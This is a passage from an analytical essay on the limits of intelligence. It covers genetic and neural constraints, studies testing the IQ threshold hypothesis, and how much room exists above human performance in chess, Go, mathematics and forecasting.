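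The assumption about frequency matters more. If the helpful versions have frequency *p*, the best combination's lead becomes √(2*N*(1 − *p*)/*p*), which shrinks as those versions become more common.

| Assumptions | Best combination, in genetic SDs above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10,000 variants, equal effects, frequency one half | 141 |
| The same, but effects follow an exponential distribution | 100 |
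| 10,000 variants, equal effects, helpful versions at 80% | 71 |
| 10,000 variants, equal effects, helpful versions at 90% | 47 |
| 1,000 variants, equal effects, helpful versions at 90% | 15 |

In Hsu's data, the versions that lower ability appear to have frequencies of 10 to 20 per cent, so the rows for 80 and 90 per cent match his evidence better than the first row. Even 15 standard deviations would be far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

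### Why the sum is not a forecast

If genes account for 60 per cent of the variance in IQ, one genetic standard deviation is worth 15 × √0.6, or about 11.6 points, and 141 standard deviations are worth more than 1,600. Adding that to the average of 100 gives an IQ of about 1,700, which is no more meaningful than Chollet's IQ of 10,000. The calculation is based on a count of helpful variants, and we can't use it to predict what a person who had them all could do.

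It also assumes that the effects keep adding up, as they seem to among people alive today. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* found a straight-line relationship between polygenic scores and later outcomes. People three standard deviations above average on the score were about one to two standard deviations above average in adult cognitive and educational outcomes. Hsu argues that this is to be expected because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, a point also used in Yudkowsky's argument for shared mental machinery, so selection works mainly on variants that help on their own.

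But everyone alive is in a narrow part of the range. With harmful versions at 10 per cent, the average person carries 2,000 harmful copies and almost everyone carries between 1,870 and 2,130. The best combination carries none. A curve can look straight over so short a stretch. Suppose that someone *x* standard deviations up in helpful variants had an ability of

20 × (1 − *e*^(−*x*/20))

At *x* = 3 this gives 2.8, which is hard to distinguish from 3, but it never exceeds 20. Such a bend could be invisible in IQ scores, because test makers choose the shape of the score distribution.

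Nobody could assemble such a combination today. Hsu estimated that choosing among ten embryos might produce a gain of about one standard deviation if a polygenic score captured 60 or 70 per cent of the variance. The within-family effects on school achievement that researchers have measured imply an expected gain of less than a quarter of that.

### What breeders have achieved

Plant and animal breeders have changed traits by much more than the variation seen in people. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow on an American experiment with maize that began in the late nineteenth century. In each generation, the experimenters bred one line from the plants with the most oil in their kernels and another from those with the least. After more than 100 generations, the two lines differed by about 32 of the original standard deviations, and the high line was still improving. Most of the gap is above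 the starting point, since the original maize was only about 5 per cent oil and the low line couldn't fall below zero. New mutations probably helped.

This is good evidence that a population can contain the genetic variants needed to produce individuals far outside its current range. However, oil content is a simple trait, and selection for it also led to small kernels and poor yields. In dairy breeding, additive predictions work well for milk, but Holstein cows also became less fertile as their yields rose.

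Selective breeding can bring a trait close to a biological limit, as it has with egg laying in chickens. Wild hens lay roughly one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. A hen needs about a day to form an egg, so breeders can't go much further. They could not have found this limit by comparing wild hens with one another.

The best-known attempt to breed for a mental skill stopped making progress much sooner. In the 1920s the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding one line of rats that made few errors in a maze and another that made many. After seven generations the two lines' error scores hardly overlapped, but further selection did little to separate them. In 1949 L. V. Searle reported that the "maze-bright" rats were not better at learning in general. Selecting for a test score can therefore raise the score without improving the broader ability the test is meant to measure.

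### Food, skulls and wiring

A better combination of genes would still have to build a brain out of nerve cells. An adult's brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy at rest, and a newborn's uses about 65 per cent, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. A larger brain would need more food and a larger skull, which makes birth more dangerous. These limits mattered a great deal to our ancestors but matter less to people with a reliable food supply and access to caesarean sections.

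Heat is probably not what limits brains. In *Thermodynamic Constraints on Neural Dimensions, Firing Rates, Brain Temperature and Size* (2009), the neuroscientist Jan Karbowski calculated how thin nerve fibres could get before the brain overheated. Real fibres are on average at least ten times that thick.

Wiring is a harder limit to overcome. Doubling the width of an axon without myelin doubles its energy use but raises the speed of its signals by only about 40 per cent, because speed grows with the square root of width. In a brain twice as wide as ours, with eight times the volume, a signal would have to travel twice as fast to cross in the same time, so the axon would have to be four times as thick. It would then have 16 times the cross-section and twice the length, and take up 32 times the space. With myelin, speed grows in direct proportion to width, so the same fibre would take up only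 eight times the space. But a larger brain also needs more long fibres, and Scientific American reports that wiring takes up a growing share of the brain in larger species.

Large brains cope with their size by dividing into specialized areas with relatively few connections between them. Primates cope in another way, with neurons that stay small as their brains grow. A human brain therefore weighs only about 1.4 kilograms, whereas a rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh about 45 kilograms.

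Neurons can't shrink indefinitely, because thin axons are noisy. A spike starts when tiny gates in the membrane, called ion channels, let charged atoms through. The random motion of molecules sometimes opens a channel by accident. One stray opening makes no difference in a thick axon, but it can set off a spike in a thin one, as Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin worked out in *Ion-Channel Noise Places Limits on the Miniaturization of the Brain's Wiring* (2005). Laughlin told Scientific American that this makes axons "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

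Stiffer ion channels would open by accident less often, but opening them to send a signal would take more energy. So a brain can use less energy, take up less space or become more reliable only by doing worse on at least one of the other two. Laughlin doubts that this trade-off sets a hard limit on what brains can do and expects diminishing returns instead.

### What evolution traded away

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig think such trade-offs are common in the mind as well. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), they argue that if more of a mental ability were simply better, evolution would probably have supplied it. Stimulant drugs, for example, can help people who have trouble paying attention but make others perform worse. Someone who concentrates too hard on one thing can miss other things. Very strong memories can also cause harm, as they do in post-traumatic stress.

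An experiment on guppies measured one of these trade-offs. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred the fish for large or small brains, and after two generations brain size differed by about 9 per cent between the two groups. Large-brained females did better on a simple number task, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced about a fifth fewer young in their first brood.

Natural selection removes any change that leaves fewer descendants, even if it improves thinking. If greater intelligence meant having fewer children or needing more calories, that could explain why we aren't cleverer, but it wouldn't make greater intelligence impossible. Trade-offs within thinking itself are more serious, because a machine that has to divide its attention would face them too. Genetic variants that raise the risk of rare developmental disorders tend to go with lower intelligence, so the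 genetic evidence doesn't suggest that every gain in ability has a hidden drawback.

### Whether bigger brains paid off more and more

Chollet argued in 2017 that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky pointed to his usual comparison of humans with chimpanzees and to the growth of our ancestors' brains, which he takes as a sign of rising returns.

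In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he treats energy as a budget. Evolution should divide it so that one more unit does as much for survival and reproduction in the brain as in the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains instead grew several times larger, so the improvements must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, people may spend more in total on lighting once lamps become more efficient.

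This doesn't mean that each extra unit of brain was worth more than the last. Let *E* be the energy a brain uses, *q* the quality of its design and *c* the cost of a unit of energy, and suppose the benefit is 2√(*qE*). That is a clear case of diminishing returns, because doubling *E* adds only 41 per cent. The best choice is where the benefit of one more unit equals its cost:

√(*q*/*E*) = *c*, so *E* = *q*/*c*²

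If the design becomes four times as good, the ideal brain uses four times as much energy, despite the diminishing returns. The same growth would follow if the design stayed the same and energy took half as much effort to obtain, perhaps because our ancestors learnt to cook. The fossils rule out *sharply* diminishing returns if better design drove the growth, but they are consistent with moderately diminishing returns.

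Yudkowsky is cautious about the quantities. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests no strong recent selection pressure for larger brains. He also notes that brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and that a brain 25 per cent larger than average doesn't guarantee superintelligence, since some people have brains that size.

Yudkowsky also considers the objection that culture was a one-time gain. If language made it worth having a brain that could hold more knowledge, that would explain the growth without implying that more would follow. He answers that we may have barely crossed that threshold, since people can't copy a complete skill from one head to another. Like Bostrom's point about copied programs, this is an argument for the advantage of machines that share knowledge better, and we can infer little from it about what a larger brain would do by itself.

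### Limits on any thinker

Skulls, birth canals and food supply limit animals, as does the size of ion channels, which has constrained evolution for more than half a billion years. Engineers, by contrast, can change their materials. Scientific American warned in 2011 that transistors would become unpredictable at about 10 nanometres, when a single boron atom could change how they behave. Chipmakers have since redesigned transistors to depend much less on such scattered atoms.

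The trade-off between energy, noise and information applies to any physical system that thinks. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, each operation uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about seven million times that minimum. The true gap may be much smaller, because an arithmetic operation can erase many bits and the figure of 10¹⁵ is very uncertain. Still, this estimate of the gap would have to be too large by a factor of thousands before energy limited cognition to near the human level.

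Distance also limits every thinker made of parts. A larger machine has to use more of its space for connections or have slower ones, as an elephant's brain does. But Bostrom's calculation about the dwarf planet showed that a machine can grow far larger than a brain before its delays become as long.

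## Whether achievement levels off among the most able

The threshold hypothesis holds that, among people today, extra intelligence stops adding to achievement above a certain level. If so, a mind cleverer than any human would gain little from its extra ability. Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, describes the popular version, which puts that level at an IQ of about 120, a score that one person in 11 reaches. Chollet made a similar claim about scores above 130.

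If achievement levels off above some level of ability, people far above that level should achieve no more on average than people close to it. Researchers can check this by measuring ability in young people and comparing what they have achieved a few decades later. Testing only people who are already successful doesn't show whether higher ability makes success more likely. Similarly, few professional basketball players are seven feet tall, yet a man of that height is far more likely to become one than a man of six feet.

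### Children who took a university entrance test

The best-known study to have waited that long is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It found most of its more than 6,000 participants through talent searches (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001). These invited children of about 13 who had scored in the top few per cent on standardized tests at American schools to take the SAT, an entrance test for university applicants of 17 or 18. The school tests are too easy to distinguish bright children from exceptional ones, but these children's SAT scores spread out much as those of final-year pupils do.

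Lubinski and Benbow (2021) discuss more than 2,300 participants from the top 1 per cent, divided into quarters by their combined mathematical and verbal scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, people in the higher quarters were more likely to have a doctorate, a scientific publication or a patent. Lubinski and Benbow argue that when a study has a hard enough test and follows enough people for long enough, "the illusion of a threshold effect dissipates".

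If IQ follows a normal curve, the bottom quarter of the top 1 per cent has an average IQ of about 136 and the top quarter about 147. Both are above 130, so Chollet's claim predicts no difference in achievement between the two groups. A review of the study that Stewart-Williams quotes found that people's level of ability predicted how much they achieved, while their balance of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicted the field they achieved it in.

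The study also followed a much more selective group of 320 people who, before they were 13, had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on at least one half of the SAT (Kell, 2013). Vanderbilt University (2014) reports that 44 per cent of them held doctorates, including medical and law degrees, at age 38, compared with 2 per cent of the general population. In the same group, 11.3 per cent had tenure, a permanent academic post. Makel (2016) describes 259 equally high scorers from Duke University's talent search. Of these, 37 per cent had doctorates, 7.5 per cent had tenure and 9 per cent held patents by age 40.

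Comparing such figures across studies can mislead. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2015) reports on 1,650 participants in two earlier SMPY groups, chosen from the top 1 per cent in mathematics. About four decades later, 4.1 per cent had gained tenure at a major research university. The figure for the Duke group, whose scores were far rarer, was 4.3 per cent. This similarity may not mean that achievement levels off, because the Duke group was about ten years younger and the two studies may not count the same universities. The comparison between quarters is more reliable because it comes from a single study.

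The writer Erik Hoel has objected that the researchers did more than observe the children. According to a reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's essay, 95 per cent of the 1-in-10,000 group had some form of accelerated schooling. This weakens any comparison with the general population. It matters less for the comparison between quarters, because all of those children had been through a talent search, although the highest scorers may have had the most help.

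High scores also help people get into good universities, so a score could matter as a credential. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2008) partly addressed this by comparing 1,586 participants with others who had the same highest degree. People with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Some will still have gone to better universities than others, but credentials alone don't convincingly explain the difference. A threshold at 120 or 130 looks wrong, at least in science.

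### The Swedish plateau

The strongest evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men once took an ability test for military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked the scores of 59,000 men to their later wages. The men took the test at 18 or 19, and the study followed their careers for 11 years centred on the age of 40 (quoted in Wash Park Prophet, 2023). Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages.

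The top 1 per cent is only about 600 men, so their slightly lower scores could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the flat line across the top tenth, which includes nearly 6,000 men.

The test put men into nine classes, each half a standard deviation wide except for the two at the ends. The top class begins 1.75 standard deviations above average, at an IQ of about 126, and includes about 4 per cent of the population. Only one in 30 of those people would be above 145. The study therefore can't show whether men with an IQ of 150 earn more than men with an IQ of 130.

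But the cap on the scale doesn't explain the plateau, because top earners averaged about the seventh class. If the highest earners had been more able than the men below them, more of them would have been in the eighth and ninth classes, and their average would have risen.

Like a survey of basketball players, the Swedish study starts with successful people and measures their ability. As with Chollet's famous scientists, the rarity of extreme scores can hide a large advantage. Even if men with an IQ above 145 were five times as likely to reach the top 1 per cent of earners as men with an IQ between 115 and 145, they would be outnumbered there by more than 20 to one and would barely affect the average score.

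### Finland and Norway

When the University of Amsterdam (2023) announced the Swedish result, it raised the question of how far it applied to other countries. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts, using their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. His curve looks much like the Swedish one below the top tenth of earners, but above that it gets steeper instead of flattening. The average score of the top 1 per cent of earners was at the 80th percentile of ability, 12 percentiles above the average for men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Over the ten percentiles of earnings below the 90th, average ability rose by only 8 percentiles.

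Terviö also had finer scores from three tests of 40 questions each, which gave nearly the same curve as the nine classes. The Finnish records cap the highest wages, which would tend to hide a rise at the top rather than create one.

A later study by Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), covered over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. In both countries, the top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with middling earnings, and ability rose most steeply near the top of the earnings range.

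Terviö called the difference between Sweden and Finland a mystery. He suggested that some of Sweden's future top earners may not have tried very hard on the test, or that some business owners may drop out of the highest wage classes because they can take their profits as dividends. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Among Swedish men with each kind of income, one standard deviation more ability went with about 22 per cent higher earnings from work, but about 80 per cent higher income from capital. However, Terviö found that leaving out business income made little difference in Finland.

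The blogger persistentruminator suggests in *IQ & Income* that the plateau appears early in a career and has faded after 20 years. This may be true of wages in particular years, but it can't explain why the main Swedish result differs from the Finnish one, because both cover the same ages.

The Swedish plateau is poor evidence for a general limit, because larger samples from two neighbouring countries show the opposite. Patents are also a closer measure of intellectual achievement than wages. Terviö cites a study in which about 7 per cent of Finnish men with the highest score on a test of visual patterns were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

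### Looking for a bend in the line

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good*, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris (2021) looked for thresholds across a much wider range of outcomes, including education, work, health and social life. They used four long-running studies covering 48,558 people in Britain and the United States. People with higher ability in youth tended to do better on most of these measures. The researchers found no level above which higher scores stopped helping, and no harm from high ability. This counts against Chollet's suggestion that very high IQs put the brain under strain.

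A common way to look for a threshold is to fit a curve and see whether it predicts better than a straight line:

outcome = *a* + *bx* + *cx*²

where *x* is ability. If the benefits of ability shrink as it rises, *c* is negative. Brown and colleagues found that bends of this sort explained, on average, only an extra 0.1 per cent of the variance in outcomes.

Such a small effect does not rule out a plateau. Suppose an outcome rises steadily with ability up to an IQ of 120 and is flat from there on, and that ability explains 10 per cent of its variance. Because so few people are above 120, a straight line would still capture 97 per cent of the variance that ability explains. Adding a curve would explain an extra 0.16 per cent of the outcome's total variance, which is close to what the researchers dismissed as practically insignificant. If the threshold were 130, the curve would add about a tenth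 as much.

The consistency of the results is better evidence. A real threshold should produce a similar small bend in every study, but nearly all the bends that Brown and colleagues found were either tiny or failed to recur. A fall in achievement at high IQs would also have been easier to detect than a levelling off. However, a representative sample of this size would include only about 66 people with IQs above 145, so the study provides almost no evidence about them.

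Some outcomes, such as well-being, are also measured with questionnaires. Czerwinski (2025) warns that these may not measure the same thing in people of different ability, which could create a bend in the relationship between ability and the outcome, or hide one.

### Luck and the choice of careers

Average ability can stop rising with wages even if greater ability still leads to higher pay, because luck matters more in some careers than in others. Suppose that 80 per cent of the men at a certain wage have jobs that reward skill, and average 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in ability. The other 20 per cent have jobs that depend mostly on luck, and average 0.6. Together they average 1.0. At a much higher wage, the men in jobs that reward skill average 1.3, but those in jobs that depend on luck still average 0.6 and now make up 43 per cent of the total, so the overall average is still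 1.0.

Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model of how luck accumulates, by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012). Simulated people attempt a series of tasks, and each success makes the next more likely, as an early promotion can lead to others. The most able gain little from this because they already succeed nearly every time. People of moderate ability can gain a great deal, and there are far more of them, so they fill most of the places at the very top. When this effect is strong enough, the most successful people are on average less able than those just below them, much as in Sweden.

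Careers also select for more than ability. A university might, for example, hire people only if their ability and drive, each measured in standard deviations above average, add up to at least four. Someone with an ability of one would need a drive of three, and vice versa. If research output depends equally on both, everyone who only just gets in will be equally productive, and a study of these lecturers will find that ability makes no difference. Yet any of them would have been less productive with less ability, and might not have got the job.

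SMPY largely avoids this problem because it chose people at 13, before they had careers. This may be why it finds that ability matters among extremely able people, while studies of a single profession often find little effect. For example, Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige among Swedish accountants, doctors, judges and professors were unrelated to their ability. All of these professions had already selected people for long training.

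### A few people write most of the papers

Scientific output is spread far less evenly than test scores. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two and 11 with three. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, this rule implies that the most prolific 5 per cent of authors write 44 per cent of all papers. A distribution like this is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than on a normal curve.

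It would be easy to conclude that a few scientists are dozens of times as able as their colleagues. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, offered another explanation in 1957. To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognize a worthwhile result, write it up and persist through criticism. Shockley listed eight such factors and supposed that output depends on their product:

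output = *F*₁ × *F*₂ × … × *F*₈

If output is the product of eight factors, someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague on every factor produces 1.5⁸, or nearly 26, times as much. The logarithm of output is the sum of the logarithms of the factors, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal curve. So output itself has a long upper tail, although nobody is far ahead on any single factor.

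Luck can produce a heavy tail without any differences in ability. In a model Herbert Simon published in 1955, each new paper usually goes to an existing author, with a probability proportional to the number of papers that author already has, and occasionally goes to a newcomer. Authors who happen to start early pull ahead, and the resulting distribution is close to Lotka's even though the authors are identical.

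The SMPY results show that scientists are not identical, but we can't infer from the heavy tail alone whether ability is normally distributed, heavy-tailed or equal. The tail does affect how researchers should measure achievement. The 1,650 people in the two earlier SMPY groups published 7,572 articles, or 4.6 each. If the 68 or so with tenure at major research universities averaged 80 articles, they wrote about 72 per cent of the total, and a few of them could change the average for a whole quarter of the group. Counting the people with at least one publication or patent, as Park and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

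### Beyond the human range

Achievement rises with ability within the top 1 per cent, which is evidence against a limit on useful ability at an IQ of 135 or 140. These data cannot show whether there is a much higher limit, because above an IQ of about 156, which one person in 10,000 reaches, there are too few people and too few reliable scores to tell whether the rise continues.

Several of the outcomes also have limits of their own. If 44 per cent of a group have doctorates, extra ability can't raise the rate much more than twofold. Tenured posts are limited in number, and the top 1 per cent of earners would still be 1 per cent if everyone became much cleverer. Such outcomes reflect the advantage of being cleverer than one's rivals, which can be large even when the difference in what people can do is small. Patents and proofs are more useful here because their number isn't fixed.

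A machine may also lack opportunities that able people usually have. The very able people in these studies could enrol at a university, apply for jobs and work in a laboratory, so the link between their scores and their achievements depends partly on those opportunities. Shockley's model multiplies eight factors, so a machine twice as good as a leading scientist on all of them would produce 256 times as much. If it were a thousand times better at finding problems but had no means of carrying out the experiments, it would produce nothing.

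## How much room there is above the best humans, task by task

For some tasks, we have better evidence about a ceiling than comparisons between people can give. Mathematicians can occasionally work out the best possible performance. On other tasks, a machine already outperforms every person, so the ceiling must be at least as high as the machine's performance.

### Too easy or too unpredictable

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give two reasons why a task might leave little room above human performance. It may be so easy, like noughts and crosses, that people already do it almost perfectly. Or it may have a low ceiling, meaning it is so hard that even a superintelligence couldn't do it well.

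A task can be "easy" in this sense and still take a lifetime to master. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved by computer that draughts on the standard 64-square board ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the champion for much of the twentieth century, lost only seven games in 45 years, so no player could have done much better against him than draw nearly every game.

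Heninger and Johnson's main example of a low ceiling is chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so someone who measures the starting point slightly wrong soon knows almost nothing about where the system is. They write that after about ten days, large weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

Heninger (2023) worked through a smaller case, a pinball bouncing among round disks. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about 5, so twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, would then be about 2.4 centimetres, roughly the width of a disk. Quantum mechanics makes some uncertainty on the atomic scale unavoidable, so nobody can predict the ball's path much beyond twelve bounces.

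Someone who can judge the ball's position to within a millimetre loses track of it after two bounces. The ceiling is 12 bounces, six times as many, but reaching it would take measurements ten million times as fine. Cleverness adds very little, because each extra bounce requires five times the accuracy.

Even so, a pinball player can use the flippers to hit the ball again after a bounce or two, so they never need to see 12 bounces ahead. One comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues more generally that the more someone can control outcomes, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. Another, on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay, adds that a good plan would avoid relying on unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop a machine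 from outsmarting humanity.

Heninger and Johnson don't claim that it would. They say there are undoubtedly many tasks with ample room to do better than humans, and that even in simple chaotic systems it is often possible to predict averages. For example, anyone can forecast that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature there on a given day next July.

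### Why a better forecaster may hardly score better

Chance can hide differences in skill as well as limit them. Forecasters usually measure accuracy by squared error, also called the Brier score. They count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the forecast probability and square the result. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected error is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

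The first term on the right, *p*(1 − *p*), is the irreducible error. Only the second depends on the forecaster.

For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, so it is off by ten percentage points but scores less than 5 per cent worse. Over 64 questions like this one, the worse forecaster would score better about one time in five. It would take roughly 340 questions for the expected gap in average score to be twice its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an average.

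Even when two forecasters have nearly equal scores, the difference between them can be worth a lot. If a share costs 60p and pays £1 when an event happens, a buyer who knows that the true probability is 0.7 expects a profit of 10p, or 17 per cent.

### Chess and Go

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, where only the gap between two players matters. If a player is rated *D* points above an opponent, the player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, is

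1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated person, has been at about 2,840 in recent years, while the volunteers who test chess programs rate the best ones above 3,600. A gap of 760 points gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.012 per game, equivalent to one draw and 39 losses in 40 games. This figure is rough because the programs earn their ratings almost entirely against each other.

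In Go, the South Korean player Shin Jinseo has the highest human rating, about 3,850 on a similar scale. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 in 2017. Taken at face value, that gap means Shin would win about one game in 2,000 against it, though the two ratings come from different pools of players.

Ratings don't show how close anyone is to perfect play. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that if people were 99 per cent of the way to perfect chess and machines 99.9 per cent, the machines might still win every time. He suggests measuring the gap with handicaps instead. When programs first beat the world champion in the 1990s, an extra pawn was enough to put the human ahead again. It now takes about 2.4 pawns, so the best human play must be at least that far from perfect. According to Alexander, three pawns is about three times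 the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

Computers have worked out perfect play in chess only for positions with seven pieces or fewer. From the normal starting position, the best programs draw with each other so often that tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced openings. This suggests that chess, like draughts, is a draw with perfect play, and that a perfect player would seldom beat today's best programs. Results in ordinary games therefore appear to have a ceiling well above the human level, although there may still be room for improvement in handicap games.

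There is no sign of a ceiling in Go, where a program can evidently be far better than the best humans and still far from perfect. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that a program trained to exploit weaknesses could beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97 per cent of games by luring it into misjudging large encircled groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learnt the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

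The machines' lead in these games comes from both judgement and the amount of search. AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network to judge positions and a search to look ahead. DeepMind rated the network without search at 3,055, the level of a strong professional but well below Shin, so search added more than 2,000 points. Comparing the network alone with Shin is a little unfair to it, since he would also play worse without looking ahead. Judgement can also replace a great deal of search. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish in 2017 while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions a second.

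### Mathematics

A proof is either right or wrong, so mathematics doesn't have the irreducible error that forecasters face. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from them. This limits every thinker, but it doesn't show how many provable statements people have failed to prove.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved one of the most famous of those, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

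Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim as written in the file. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that it can't confirm the claim is actually the Riemann Hypothesis, so other people had to check that. A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains its main mathematics library, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument.

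Alpöge also claims to have proved the broader generalized Riemann hypothesis, but IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the certificate covers only the classical version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided whether to award the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

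OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September concerned a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released their own results the same day, on how a smooth outside force can make some fluid equations break down. Neither claim has a published certificate like the one for the Riemann hypothesis, so both deserve somewhat less confidence for now.

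It is hard to say how much of the Riemann proof a person could have found. Alpöge chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart to the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end, some of which he hadn't yet mastered. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human fully understood the proof.

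The first version ran to about 17 million lines. Within days, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*. Mathlib, which people wrote mostly by hand, is many times longer, so people could have written an argument of this length, but they lacked the idea. This suggests that Claude succeeded through better judgement or broader knowledge as well as more work, though it may have tried a great many ideas to find the right one.

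The proof shows that there was room above what the best humans had achieved, and nobody has found a sign of where it ends. The problem had been open for 167 years, but that doesn't mean machines are 167 years ahead of people, because many experts saw no clear way in and spent little time on it.

### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. One of the easier ones to test is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

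At first, the best human forecasters outperformed AI. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) found that the leading models of the time did worse than superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the best bots in four successive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the Pros led every time. The bots' scores against them were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, and only the second could easily have been due to chance. As of May 2026, the Pros were still ahead of individual bots.

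AI systems then caught up with superforecasters on some measures. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, consists of questions about real events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

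On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament open to everyone, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A year earlier, a simple bot that Metaculus ran had finished 37th of 551.

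Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that ForecastBench compares the newest AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better than individuals. The institute had already listed the age of its human forecasts as a caveat, and it planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

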